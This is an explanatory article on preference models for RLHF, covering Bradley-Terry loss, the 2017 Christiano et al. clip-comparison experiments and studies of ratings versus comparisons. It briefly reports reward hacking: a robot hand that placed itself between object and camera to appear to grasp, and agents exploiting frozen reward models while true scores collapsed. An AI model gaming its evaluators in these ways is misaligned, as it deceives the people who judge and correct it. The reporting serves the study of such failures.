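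If the labeller had picked the other answer, the loss would have been 1.17 and each score would have moved by 0.69. Surprising choices therefore change the scores more than expected ones. This also determines where the gap stops widening when labellers disagree. Suppose three labellers prefer A to B and one prefers B. If P is the predicted chance that A is preferred, the three choices widen the gap in proportion to 3(1 − P), and the fourth narrows it in proportion to P. These effects balance at P = 0.75, where the gap is ln 3. If all four prefer A, no choice narrows the gap, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

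A pairwise loss pushes the two scores by equal amounts in opposite directions, but the squared-error loss for ratings, (r − rating)², can raise both. If the answers have scores of 1.2 and 0.4 and ratings of 2 and 1, the slopes of the loss are −1.6 and −1.2, and a step of size 0.1 raises the scores to 1.36 and 0.52.

Using squared error also assumes a model of the labeller. Minimising it gives the most probable scores if each rating equals the true quality plus a normally distributed error, with an average of zero and the same spread for every rating. A lenient labeller breaks that assumption because their errors average above zero.

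Scores that fit accurate ratings also predict choices well. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) shows that reducing the squared error of individual scores also reduces a bound on the error in the gaps between scores. If every score is within 0.2 of its true value, every gap is within 0.4. But the gaps can be exactly right even when the scores are wrong, for example when every score is 100 too high.

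The Bradley-Terry model extends to rankings of several responses if we assume the labeller picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. This version is called the Plackett-Luce model. If responses A, B and C have worths of 9, 3 and 1, the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 9/13 × 3/4 = 0.52. Developers can also split a ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that, for a simple class of reward models, both methods converge on the true scores, but fitting whole rankings uses the data more efficiently. According to *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF, almost everyone in practice trains on pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss and keeps any ratings separately.

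### Why a labeller's scale doesn't affect their choices

Let q(A) and q(B) be the qualities of two answers, and let g be the labeller's personal scale, which turns quality into a rating. Assume only that g is strictly increasing, so a better answer gets a higher rating. A labeller who makes no errors picks A when g(q(A)) is greater than g(q(B)).

- If q(A) > q(B), then g(q(A)) > g(q(B)), because g is increasing. The labeller picks A.
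- If q(A) < q(B), then g(q(A)) < g(q(B)) for the same reason. The labeller picks B.
- If q(A) = q(B), the two numbers are equal and the labeller has no preference.

The choice therefore depends only on which answer is better, whatever g is. Lenient labellers, strict ones and those who bunch their ratings near the top of the scale all pick the same answer. The scale can change from one pair to the next, so a labeller whose standards rise over several months still makes the same choices.

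The proof requires the same g for both answers, so it doesn't cover pairs that a developer builds from different people's ratings. In those pairs, a worse answer that a lenient labeller rated 7 can rank above a better answer that a strict labeller rated 5. Graded comparisons also have part of this problem, because labellers can disagree about what counts as "much better".

Differences of taste remain too. No increasing scale can turn a preference for short answers into a preference for long ones. Bradley describes a small experiment from the 1952 paper in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. Each judge made 15 comparisons, and each diet appeared in 10 of them:

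| Diet | Wins with judge 1 | Wins with judge 2 | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The diets hardly differ in their totals, but judge 1 nearly always rejected the first diet and judge 2 liked it best. A single set of scores fitted to the totals describes neither judge. Thurstone had warned that pooling a group's judgments was safe only if the group wasn't split by prejudices for or against particular features.

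One remedy is to fit several sets of scores at once. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) does this mainly for choices made by language models, but also for human answers to the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. Fitting the human answers took the equivalent of about 2.6 orderings. A standard reward model gives each response only one score, so it has to average over these orderings.

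### Why the zero point is arbitrary

Suppose a developer adds 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt and subtracts 50 from the score of every answer to another. Each pairwise comparison involves answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels:

(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The predicted choices and the loss stay the same, so no amount of such data can determine c(x). A score of 3 for an answer about insomnia and a score of 2 for an answer about tax therefore don't show that the first answer is better. Sun and colleagues argue for collecting comparisons across prompts, which could link the two scales.

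The unknown constant does no harm when a language model trains on the scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that it also leaves the best policy unchanged. For the RLHF objective, the best policy is

best policy(y | x) = starting policy(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting policy and Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Adding c(x) to every score multiplies both the exponential term and Z(x) by e^(c(x)/β), so the two changes cancel.

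Direct preference optimisation depends on the same cancellation. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β ln(best policy(y | x) / starting policy(y | x)) + β ln Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which has too many terms to compute. But β ln Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels out of the pairwise loss, and developers can train the policy directly on the pairs. It would not cancel out of a squared-error loss on separate ratings.

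The constant can do harm when an agent earns a reward at every step and can end its run early. Adding 1 to each step's reward makes longer runs more valuable, while subtracting 1 can make it more rewarding to stop early. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal such a shift, because it adds the same total to both.

Anyone who uses these models therefore has to choose a zero point. Thurstone set one item's score to zero, and Bradley and Terry made the worths add up to 1. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to have an average of zero and a constant standard deviation. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes a similar system that rescaled its rewards every 100,000 steps to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. Its designers chose that standard deviation by experiment, because reinforcement learning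 is very sensitive to the size of rewards. For language models, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting a running average, which it calls reward centring.

Unlike shifting the zero point, changing the spread of the scores changes the predicted choices. Doubling every score, for example, turns a predicted probability of 75% into 90%. The labellers' choices therefore determine the spread, but only relative to how inconsistent the labellers are. In the policy objective, doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

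### What determines the size of the gaps

A labeller who says only "A is better" doesn't say how much better, so the size of the gap has to be inferred from how often labellers disagree or make mistakes. If they all agreed and never erred, scores of 0, 1 and 2 would fit their choices just as well as scores of 0, 1 and 100. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with unlimited data, comparisons with logistic noise reveal more about the reward than perfect comparisons do, because they contain cardinal information (the sizes of the differences) as well as ordinal information (the ranking).

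The gaps between scores matter because training maximises the average score. Suppose one policy always writes the middle of three answers, and another writes the best answer half the time and the worst the other half. If the answers score 0, 1 and 2, both policies average 1, but if the best answer scores 100 instead, the second policy averages 50. The gaps also determine how far training moves the policy. Under the formula for the best policy, a gap of ln 3 between two answers multiplies the odds of writing the better one by 3 if β is 1, and by about 59,000 if β is 0.1.

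Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly if a developer uses it just to pick the best of several, because any increasing transformation of the scores leads to the same pick. This argument doesn't apply to training a model to maximize average reward.

Skalse and colleagues also warn that their result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and real labellers may not follow it. In Sun and colleagues' RLHF setting, much of the randomness comes from which labeller sees the pair. Each labeller has a fixed bias for or against each response, and the Bradley-Terry model follows if the differences between these biases have a logistic distribution. In this setting, the reward gap measures how widely labellers agree, which may not match how much the difference between the responses matters to them.

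The model also assumes the same amount of noise for every pair. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example in which one difference is one and a half times the other, but people notice both 71% of the time because their impressions of the items separated by the larger difference vary more. A Bradley-Terry model would give both pairs a reward gap of 0.90. So if labellers' impressions of poems vary more than their impressions of proofs, the same difference in quality will produce a smaller reward gap between two poems than between two proofs.

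### Allowing for random answers

Careless errors don't fit the standard model well. When two answers' scores differ by 6, the model predicts that a labeller will pick the worse one about once in 400 comparisons. But people misread instructions or click the wrong button even when the better answer is obvious. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) separates these random labels from consistent misjudgments of preference strength, and treats the random ones as a much harder problem for training.

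Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so the predicted chance of preferring A becomes

P = 0.05 + 0.9 · σ(r(A) − r(B))

This probability never falls below 5% or rises above 95%. The table shows the loss when the labeller picks the answer that the reward model scores lower:

| Score gap | Standard loss | Loss with 10% random answers |
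|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 2.38 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 2.95 |
| 12 | 12.00 | 3.00 |

At a gap of 6, the standard loss pushes each score in the wrong direction with a gradient of almost 1. The allowance reduces this to about 0.04, so one careless click has little effect on a well-supported gap. At a gap of 0.8, where the labeller may well have had a good reason for the choice, the allowance hardly changes the loss.

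The allowance also makes the reward model discount surprising choices that are correct. If the model scores a fluent answer with a subtle error much higher than the alternative, it will discount the choice of the one expert who spots the error, just as it would a misclick.

The assumed error rate also changes the reward gaps. If labellers prefer one response 90% of the time, its reward is 2.20 higher under the standard model and 2.83 higher under the version that assumes 10% of choices are random. At 95% agreement, the standard gap is 2.94, but the other version has no finite gap because random choices account for all the disagreement. Chawla and colleagues use the same formula but estimate the share of random choices from the data, separately for each ordering.

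## What did the 2017 experiments with short video clips show?

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used the Bradley-Terry model to train simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's choices between short video clips. Their tasks were much harder than those in earlier preference research, and included controlling robots with dozens of ways to move and playing Atari games that the agent saw only as images. They showed that a few hours of human judgment could be enough to train such agents. They also argued that people give comparisons more consistently than scores, but offered much less evidence for this.

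### Three processes running at once

The system ran three processes in parallel:

1. The agent acted in its environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy to collect more predicted reward.
2. A program picked pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and showed them to a person, who compared them.
3. The reward model trained on the comparisons collected so far.

The processes ran asynchronously, so the reward kept changing while the policy was learning from it. The researchers chose reinforcement learning algorithms that work well with changing rewards.

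Each clip lasted between 1 and 2 seconds. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) shows the screen for the game Qbert, with two clips side by side above four buttons: "Left is better", "Right is better", "It's a tie" and "Can't tell". The two clips usually began in different situations, unlike the snippets Wilson and colleagues used. A person might have to compare a robot in mid-stride with one already lying on the floor.

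The reward model scored every moment of a clip, and the clip's score was the sum. If one clip's three moments score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 and another's score 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.4, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that a person will prefer the first clip 69% of the time. If the person does, training raises the scores of all three of its moments by the same amount, because the choice doesn't indicate which moment was responsible. Only other comparisons, in which similar moments appear alongside better or worse ones, can provide that information.

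Christiano and colleagues normally trained three reward models, each on its own random sample of the comparisons. The samples were drawn with replacement, so each included some comparisons several times and left others out. The program put the three models' scores on a common scale and averaged them to get the agent's reward.

The three models also helped determine which clips were shown. The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, used each model to predict the person's choice, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the models gave the left clip a 90%, 85% and 95% chance of winning, a person's answer would probably improve them little. An answer was more useful when they gave it 90%, 20% and 60%, because at least one of those estimates had to be far off.

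People made more of their comparisons early in training. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from a policy that still moved at random. After that, the rate of questions was proportional to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

where T is the number of time steps so far. The rate halved by the two-millionth step and fell to a quarter by the six-millionth. This gave the reward model a reasonable start but kept some questions for behaviour that only a trained agent produces.

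### What the labellers saw and what they cost

The main experiments used tasks that already had a reward function. The researchers hid it from the agent during training and used it afterwards to measure performance. They also removed other clues about the reward. A simulated robot's run normally ends when the robot falls over, which could itself reveal that falling matters, so they replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. In the Atari games, they covered the score with a black rectangle.

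Most of the labellers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. All of them were instructed to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in it. They also received specific rules for the robots. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the rule was to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right or, if the clips were roughly tied, the one in which the centre was higher. For the Atari games, they played the game for five minutes before comparing clips.

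An average comparison took 3 to 5 seconds, so the 700 comparisons for a robot task would take between 35 minutes and an hour. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns, since human judgment already cost about as much as the computing.

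For each Atari game, people compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, so they saw at most 275,000 of the 50 million time steps, or 0.55%.

### Eight simulated robots

For each robot task, the researchers trained one agent on 700 human comparisons. They trained others on 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons from a synthetic oracle, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. A final group learned from the true reward at every step.

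In all eight tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, but they improved less steadily. Depending on the task, 700 human comparisons were about as useful as 350 to 700 perfect ones from the oracle.

People's feedback worked better than the oracle's for Ant, a four-legged robot. The researchers told people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which helped it learn to walk. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but the bonus worked less well. Because the advantage came from these instructions, people who rated single clips under the same instructions might have provided it too.

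Agents trained with 1,400 oracle comparisons did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, even though the oracle's answers contain less information than the reward they come from. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it rewarded any behaviour that usually led to high reward later. A peer reviewer found this explanation unsatisfying and asked for a more rigorous analysis. In the published version, Christiano and colleagues add that the cause may have been a change in the relative size of the rewards, or a bonus that encouraged the agent to vary its actions. An agent's final performance is therefore an imperfect measure of how good the comparisons were.

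The results with human feedback also come from a single run for each task, while the other robot results are averages of five runs. For two of the eight robots, one of the researchers did the labelling because time was short.

The result of a single training run can easily be misleading. Rahtz's *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) describes an eight-month attempt to rebuild the system. After training an agent on a simple task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, Rahtz ran the same job three more times with the same settings, and it succeeded only once. This kind of luck could explain the differences between human and oracle comparisons on any one task, but it is less likely to explain the broad pattern across eight tasks.

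### Seven Atari games

The Atari games were harder. Agents trained on the oracle's comparisons matched or nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong, and eventually came close in Seaquest and Qbert. They improved in Space Invaders and Breakout but never did as well as agents trained on the true reward.

Comparisons made by people worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of comparisons from the oracle. They often worked about as well as a set of oracle comparisons 40% smaller. Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: people made mistakes, different contractors judged the same agent by different standards, and contractors worked at uneven times, so too many comparisons came from the same stage of training. The researchers did not measure how much each contributed.

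Qbert was the clearest failure. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colours and avoiding enemies. An agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, although one trained on the oracle's comparisons eventually played well. Since both agents learned from comparisons, the format alone can't explain the failure. The researchers thought that short clips of Qbert might be confusing. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, the 2018 follow-up, partly supports this. Over 25 steps, a reward model trained on human choices did not distinguish between changing one tile and changing two, while a model trained on the oracle's choices did. Over 1,000 steps, both models tracked the true score well.

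In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did much better than the one trained on the oracle's feedback, and it also beat the one trained on the game's own score. An agent scores by overtaking cars, which it almost never manages by moving at random. The oracle therefore had little to reward at first, but people gave credit for any progress towards passing a car.

Leike and colleagues report that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, such as Qbert and Breakout, which is a blunter description than the paper's. It is hard to reconcile with the paper's Breakout results, in which agents trained on oracle comparisons scored 20, or 50 with enough comparisons.

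The follow-up also shows how much these scores depend on the algorithm that trains the policy. Its designers kept the comparison format but replaced the algorithm, along with some smaller details. The table gives the scores with comparisons from the oracle:

| Game | 2017 system, 5,500 comparisons | 2018 system, 6,800 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 |
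| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 |
| Qbert | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 |

The new system did far better in Enduro and Breakout and far worse in BeamRider and Qbert. The extra 1,300 comparisons can't account for both changes. So the score in any one game is weak evidence for or against comparisons.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

The researchers also taught agents three new behaviours that had no reward function, giving the feedback themselves:

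- Hopper learned to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.
- Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in less than an hour.
- The Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, from about 1,300 comparisons. It stayed almost exactly level for much of the time but became confused when the background changed.

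During the hour of comparisons used to teach the backflip, the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip by hand, combining the robot's rotation, height and speed. This function produced a backflip, but they judged it much less elegant than the one learned from comparisons.

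No score exists for an elegant backflip, so the evidence consists of videos and the opinion of the people who trained the robot. The demonstration is a good argument for using human judgment instead of a hand-written formula when a behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to define. It doesn't show that the judgments had to be comparisons, because nobody tried to teach the same backflip with ratings.

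People can also judge only what the video shows. OpenAI describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. Numerical ratings would have had the same problem, since raters would have watched the same video.

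### Why people had to keep comparing

The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time to see which ones mattered. They used the oracle's comparisons for these tests, 700 for each robot and about 5,500 for each game.

Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training worked badly, because the reward model was then trained only on the clumsy behaviour of an untrained agent. As the agent improved, it reached situations that nobody had judged, and the reward model's predictions for them could be far too high. In Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies.

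The follow-up team found the same weakness when they took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three of nine games, the new agents found loopholes that earned more and more predicted reward while their true scores collapsed. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* reports no lasting problem of this kind when people or the oracle kept answering questions during training, because the bad behaviour soon appeared in clips, which then lost their comparisons.

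Comparisons have an advantage that Christiano and colleagues didn't test. MacGlashan and colleagues' dog experiment suggests that people who judge an agent throughout its training may change their standards as it improves. That would distort ratings pooled across training but not choices within a pair.

Choosing pairs on which the reward models disagreed mattered less, and in some tasks it made performance worse than choosing pairs at random. The follow-up team found no benefit from it, and because it also slowed training, they went back to random pairs and a single reward model.

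### Clips and single frames

In another test on the robots, Christiano and colleagues replaced each clip with a single frame. Agents did much worse with the same number of comparisons, and the researchers estimate that matching the earlier results would have taken significantly more. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame, so comparing two 25-frame clips taught the reward model more than comparing two single frames, but much less than 25 times as much. This is unsurprising, since neighbouring frames look alike and each comparison yields only one choice, however many frames the clips contain.

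The best clip length depends on how long people take to judge the clips. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers tried to choose the shortest length at which this was true. In the published version, Christiano and colleagues report that cutting clips to less than 1 or 2 seconds saved hardly any time in early experiments.

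Suppose a person needs 3 seconds to understand the situation, plus 1 second for each second of video. Comparing 0.1-second clips then takes 3.1 seconds, and comparing 1.5-second clips takes 4.5 seconds, so the person sees 15 times as much behaviour in 45% more time. Clips of 15 seconds would contain ten times as much video as 1.5-second clips, but each comparison would take 18 seconds, four times as long, and each added frame would be less useful.

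Short clips also made it practical for the researchers to collect so many comparisons. Akrour and colleagues had used comparisons of whole runs. With short clips, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time.

Some later researchers found such clips too short. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes a study in which people rated clips of Hopper and Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a target. People couldn't judge 50-step clips properly, whereas the 1.5-second clips used in 2017 contained between 15 and 60 steps, depending on the robot. The researchers therefore allowed up to 200 steps, but not many more, because long clips make it harder for a reward model to learn which moments mattered. However, the newer study asked for ratings, and people comparing two clips may need less context.

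### Do people add up the rewards in a clip?

The 2017 method assumes that people tend to prefer the clip with the larger total reward. Another peer reviewer of the paper by Christiano and colleagues suspected that people also consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends. For example, a person who watches a car speeding towards a wall knows that something has gone wrong before seeing the crash.

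Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested an alternative based on regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end))

where V is the total reward that a perfect agent could still collect from a given situation.

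In a simple example, an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away, so V(start) is −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the 2017 model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The first clip ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If regret replaces reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, the prediction is that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time, which seems much closer to what they would do.

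Knox and colleagues collected people's choices in a simple driving game on a grid. The regret model predicted these choices better than the sum of rewards did, and agents trained with it behaved more the way people wanted.

The 2017 instructions may have reduced this problem by telling contractors to judge only the events they witnessed and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Both instructions push people towards adding up what happens in the clip. Training people with instructions can have this effect. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained people to follow either rule, and their choices then fitted that rule closely. But people who rate a single clip can also look ahead, so the problem comes from using short clips, not from comparing them.

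### Fitting an oracle's exact scores

Only one of the 2017 experiments directly compared numerical ratings with pairwise comparisons, and its feedback came from an oracle instead of people. In one version, the oracle reported the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict these totals with a squared-error loss. In the usual version, the oracle reported only which clip had the higher total, and the reward model learned from that with a pairwise loss.

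Comparisons worked much better than numerical ratings on the robot tasks. On the Atari games, the two methods often gave very different results, but neither was consistently better.

Christiano and colleagues think the robot result arose because the size of the rewards varied so much. Suppose the reward model's predictions are 10% too low for two clips with total rewards of 300 and 3, giving errors of 30 and 0.3. The slope of the squared error is twice the error, so it is a hundred times larger for the first clip. Training can end up mostly fitting a few clips with very large totals, even if the agent would learn its first steps from the clips with small totals. With a pairwise loss, the slope from any one comparison with respect to a clip's score is at most 1 in size.

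The Atari games didn't have this difficulty, because the researchers limited every reward to between −1 and 1. In effect, the reward model only had to predict whether a reward was positive, negative or zero. The same limit wouldn't work for the robots, because their reward has to be higher for running fast than for running slowly.

This experiment tests how well a neural network learns from scores and from comparisons. It doesn't test whether people can give calibrated scores, because the oracle's scores were perfectly calibrated, with none of the errors that leniency, fatigue or the influence of the previous clip can cause. The oracle's comparisons came from the same totals, so they contained no information that the scores lacked. The problem with the scores on the robot tasks must therefore have arisen in fitting the network to them.

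The result doesn't carry over directly to human ratings. A scale from 1 to 7 has no very large values, so the difficulty with very large totals might mostly disappear. But human ratings would also introduce differences between labellers, which were absent with the oracle. A fair test of human ratings could therefore have come out better or worse than this one.

Later researchers have treated the experiment in the same way, as a question about losses. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, cite the mixed Atari results as one reason to ask when a pairwise loss helps if the numerical rewards are already available. They study rewards of the form

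reward = f(prompt, response) + b(prompt)

where b is a part of the reward that depends only on the prompt and that the reward model may be unable to learn. Like the constant c(x) in the pairwise loss, b cancels out of the difference between two responses to one prompt. In the simplest models they study, this helps when b would cause large errors, but it can make the estimates noisier when b is small or easy to learn. Neither loss is always better.

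That explanation fits language models better than the 2017 robots, because two clips that begin in different situations have no shared part to cancel. Lee and colleagues also keep the size of each difference, while the 2017 comparisons recorded only which clip was preferred. For the robots, the varying size of the rewards remains the more natural explanation.

### The claim that people compare more consistently

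Christiano and colleagues say they chose comparisons mainly for consistency. They found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons of clips than consistent scores, especially for the robots and for new behaviours such as the backflip. In their introduction, they say more cautiously that comparisons were easier "in some domains".

They give no measurement to support this. The main text has no figures for how often people agreed with one another or with their own earlier answers, in either format. The first appendix lists the technical settings, and the second reproduces the instructions for contractors, which cover only comparisons and include no rating scale or description of what a good or bad score would mean. The claim is best read as a report of what the researchers noticed while developing the system. It is believable, given how differently people use rating scales in translation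 and in the laboratory, but the paper doesn't show how large the difference was or how many people it involved.

The researchers could have measured this by asking the same people to score and compare the same clips, then repeating some of the clips later. Both tasks would have needed equally careful instructions. For Hopper, for instance, people were told to look at which robot got further, then at which was higher, and this rule settles most comparisons without much thought. A scoring rule could have been just as specific, with a 4 for moving one body length to the right and a 5 for moving two. Without such a rule, people who score clips have to invent their own scale, which would account for some of their inconsistency.

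The follow-up team found that people made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their comparisons of Atari clips. These mistakes had little effect in most games. But nobody gave the same clips numerical ratings, so the error rates of the two methods can't be compared.

In a later experiment by White, Wu and colleagues (*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2023), twenty people both rated and compared clips of the same length as those in the 2017 experiments, using three of the same robots. They gave about 14 ratings a minute, each either "good" or "bad", and made 8.7 comparisons a minute. The agents learned about as well or better from the ratings. White and colleagues didn't measure how consistent the ratings were.

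## Do people judge more consistently when they compare than when they rate?

Christiano and colleagues thought that people gave comparisons more consistently than scores, but they didn't measure the difference. To measure it, researchers have had people both compare and rate the same paintings, chatbot answers, translations and video games. Some measured inter-annotator agreement, which is how much different people agree about the same items. Others checked whether one person gives the same judgment twice.

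Raw agreement rates can mislead because two people who answer at random agree half the time when they choose between two responses, but only one time in seven when they rate on a scale from 1 to 7. Researchers therefore often convert the ratings into choices before measuring agreement.

### Fifteen experts and 150 paintings

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, built the PPaint data set by asking 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting to judge 150 paintings in both formats. Five experts judged the 50 flower-and-bird paintings, five the 50 landscapes, and five the 50 figure paintings. Each expert first scored their 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared the paintings in pairs on the same five qualities and could call a tie. All five experts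 in a group compared the same 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs.

The researchers tried to test ratings fairly by giving the experts reference paintings that illustrated the levels of the scale. The experts studied these paintings before rating and could look at them again at any time.

The main measure of agreement was Kendall's W. To calculate it, Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's judgments into a ranking of the 50 paintings and added up each painting's five ranks. If all five experts agree, the best painting's total is 5 and the worst painting's is 250. The more they disagree, the closer the totals are. W is the variance of these totals divided by the largest possible variance. Identical rankings give a W of 1, and five people who rank at random get about 0.2.

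| Measure of agreement | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Average rank correlation between two experts | 0.739 | 0.621 |
| Agreement beyond chance on the same 612 pairs (Fleiss' κ) | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| Pairs on which all five experts agreed | 42.4% | 28.7% |

W was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality.

Even with the reference paintings, the experts used the rating scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores at the extremes (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. The researchers had picked good, medium and poor paintings in every category, so differences between the categories probably explain little of this variation.

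The experts also had habits when comparing paintings. Some never declared a tie, while one declared a tie in about a quarter of comparisons. The first painting won between 53% and 70% of the time, depending on the expert. If the order within pairs was random, those rates suggest a bias towards the first painting.

Part of the advantage of comparisons in W comes from extra work. The experts spent about 108 hours on comparisons and 7 on ratings. Each painting appeared in about 24 of an expert's pairs, so its place in the comparison ranking averages over about 24 judgments instead of depending on a single rating. With 50 paintings and five possible scores, the ratings also leave many paintings tied.

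Zhao and colleagues controlled for the number of judgments by converting each expert's ratings into a choice for each of the 612 pairs. Comparisons were still more consistent (last two rows of the table), though by a smaller margin on κ, which is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The researchers conclude that the comparison format itself makes judgments more consistent.

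This control equalizes the number of choices but not the effort behind them. The 612 choices derived from each expert's ratings come from only 50 scores per quality. The experts also saw each painting repeatedly while comparing, after they had already rated it. In a fairer test, they would rate every painting several times and spend as many hours rating as comparing.

A second control equalised the number of experts. The ranking from one expert's comparisons correlated at 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. For ratings, the equivalent correlation was 0.791. But three experts' ratings reached 0.910 and took less than an hour and a half in total, compared with about seven hours for one expert's comparisons. These correlations aren't strictly comparable, because each format is measured against its own five-expert ranking, and three experts contribute more to that ranking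 than one does. Still, a developer with a fixed budget might get more from additional raters than from comparisons.

Comparisons couldn't give the paintings scores from 1 to 5, so Zhao and colleagues used ratings to fix the scale. For each category and quality, they picked up to six paintings on whose ratings the experts largely agreed, and used these as anchors. They then converted the scores from comparisons with the formula

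final score = 1 + 4 · σ(a · q + b)

where q is a painting's score from the comparisons, σ is the logistic function, and a and b are numbers that bring the anchors close to their average ratings. They calculated q in two ways, one based on the Elo system for rating chess players and the other on a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. With anchors, the final scores from the two methods differed by 0.16 points on average. Without them, the difference was 0.28. The two rankings were almost identical either way, so the anchors mattered for the scale and hardly at all for the order. They also put landscapes and figure paintings on a common scale, although no expert had compared one with the other.

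### Chatbot answers that win in one format and lose in the other

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports that ratings and choices disagree in about 60% of cases. The study used 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowd workers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and thirteen others picked the better answer in each pair or called the two equal. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined three of the four judgments to check whether the ratings implied the same result as the choices.

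| | Choices: equal | Choices: first wins | Choices: second wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: first wins | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second wins | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons gave the same result for 40.6% of the pairs (13.3 + 13.1 + 14.2). For 45.0%, one format produced a winner and the other a tie. Another 14.2% (7.8 + 6.4) were reversals, in which the answer with the higher rating lost the comparison. Both formats produced a winner for 41.5% of the pairs. About a third of those were reversals, compared with about half if the judgments had been random.

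The number of ties depends partly on how the forms were designed. The comparison form told people to use the "equal" option sparingly, but someone who rates one answer at a time can't try to avoid ties. People also rated about 80% of the answers above 4 and gave many of them a 7, so equal ratings were likely.

Some of the disagreement would have occurred even within a single format, because people disagree with one another. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth person's choice with the majority choice of three others. They gave half a point when only one of the two was "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. The same scoring rule gives 63.1% agreement between ratings and choices (40.6 plus half of 45.0). So ratings agreed with choices about as well as one person's choices agreed with the majority of three others'.

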